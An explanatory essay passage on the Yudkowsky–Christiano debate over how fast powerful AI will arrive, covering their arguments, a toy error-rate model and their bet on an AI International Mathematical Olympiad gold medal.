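In late 2021 Yudkowsky debated how gradually powerful AI will arrive with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects the change to be fast but continuous. Christiano counts a takeoff as gradual if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Since the economy now takes about 20 years to double, even a gradual takeoff in this sense would bring faster growth than any on record.

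Christiano's argument rests on competition more than on the shape of past curves. Before someone builds an AI that does a valuable job very well, someone else will have built one that does it a little worse, and customers will pay for that one too. The revenue attracts investment, which pays for researchers to look for every improvement. A single project is then unlikely to find a huge improvement that all the others have missed.

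He drew some support from an experiment with chess programs that he had commissioned. A team with software from about 20 years later could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with only a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. That is a large advantage, but a rival could have matched it by spending enough on hardware, and no real team gets 20 years of progress at once. But the software of 1995 could not have reached the standard of 2015 on any realistic amount of hardware, so a new method at the frontier may allow performance that rivals can't match by spending more on hardware.

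Yudkowsky doubts that smooth trends in inputs help much in predicting when the output will cross a threshold. His favourite example is the human brain, which is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar design, yet only humans have travelled to the Moon. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, whereas AI companies select for usefulness and so would notice and sell the intermediate stages that evolution passed over.

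Both could be right about the same system. Suppose a project has 100 steps, a mistake in any one of them ruins it, and an AI's error rate per step halves every year. At an error rate of 4%, the AI finishes about 2% of such projects (0.96^100). Three years later, the error rate is 0.5% and the AI finishes 61%. Anyone who watched only the projects would see the AI go from failing almost all of them to finishing most of them in three years, while its error rate followed a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

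But for projects of ten steps, the same AI already succeeded two thirds of the time at the start. If the economy contains valuable work of every length, the gains arrive one after another and total output rises gradually, as Christiano expects. Yudkowsky's case requires an ability that is worth little until it is nearly complete and then worth a great deal. Automated AI research might be such an ability, if people have to check and join up the pieces until the last one is automated. Or it might be useful at every stage, as better programming tools already are. AI Impacts found that large jumps are rare in most technologies, which favours Christiano's view as a starting point, though few of its cases involve a technology that helps to improve itself.

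Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding predictions on which they differed, because both expected fairly smooth trends in the near term. They settled on whether an AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores. Because Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability Christiano did, it would move someone evenly split between their views to about two to one in favor of Yudkowsky's. The result is mild evidence about takeoff, because a model can pass a mathematical threshold early without any effect on the wider economy.

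World output hasn't come close to doubling in four years, so Christiano's test is still unresolved. Its result may also be hard to interpret. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep AI out of much of the economy until very late. In that case, capabilities could improve smoothly for years while output stayed near its old trend, and the takeoff would count as sudden under the test once those obstacles no longer held AI back.
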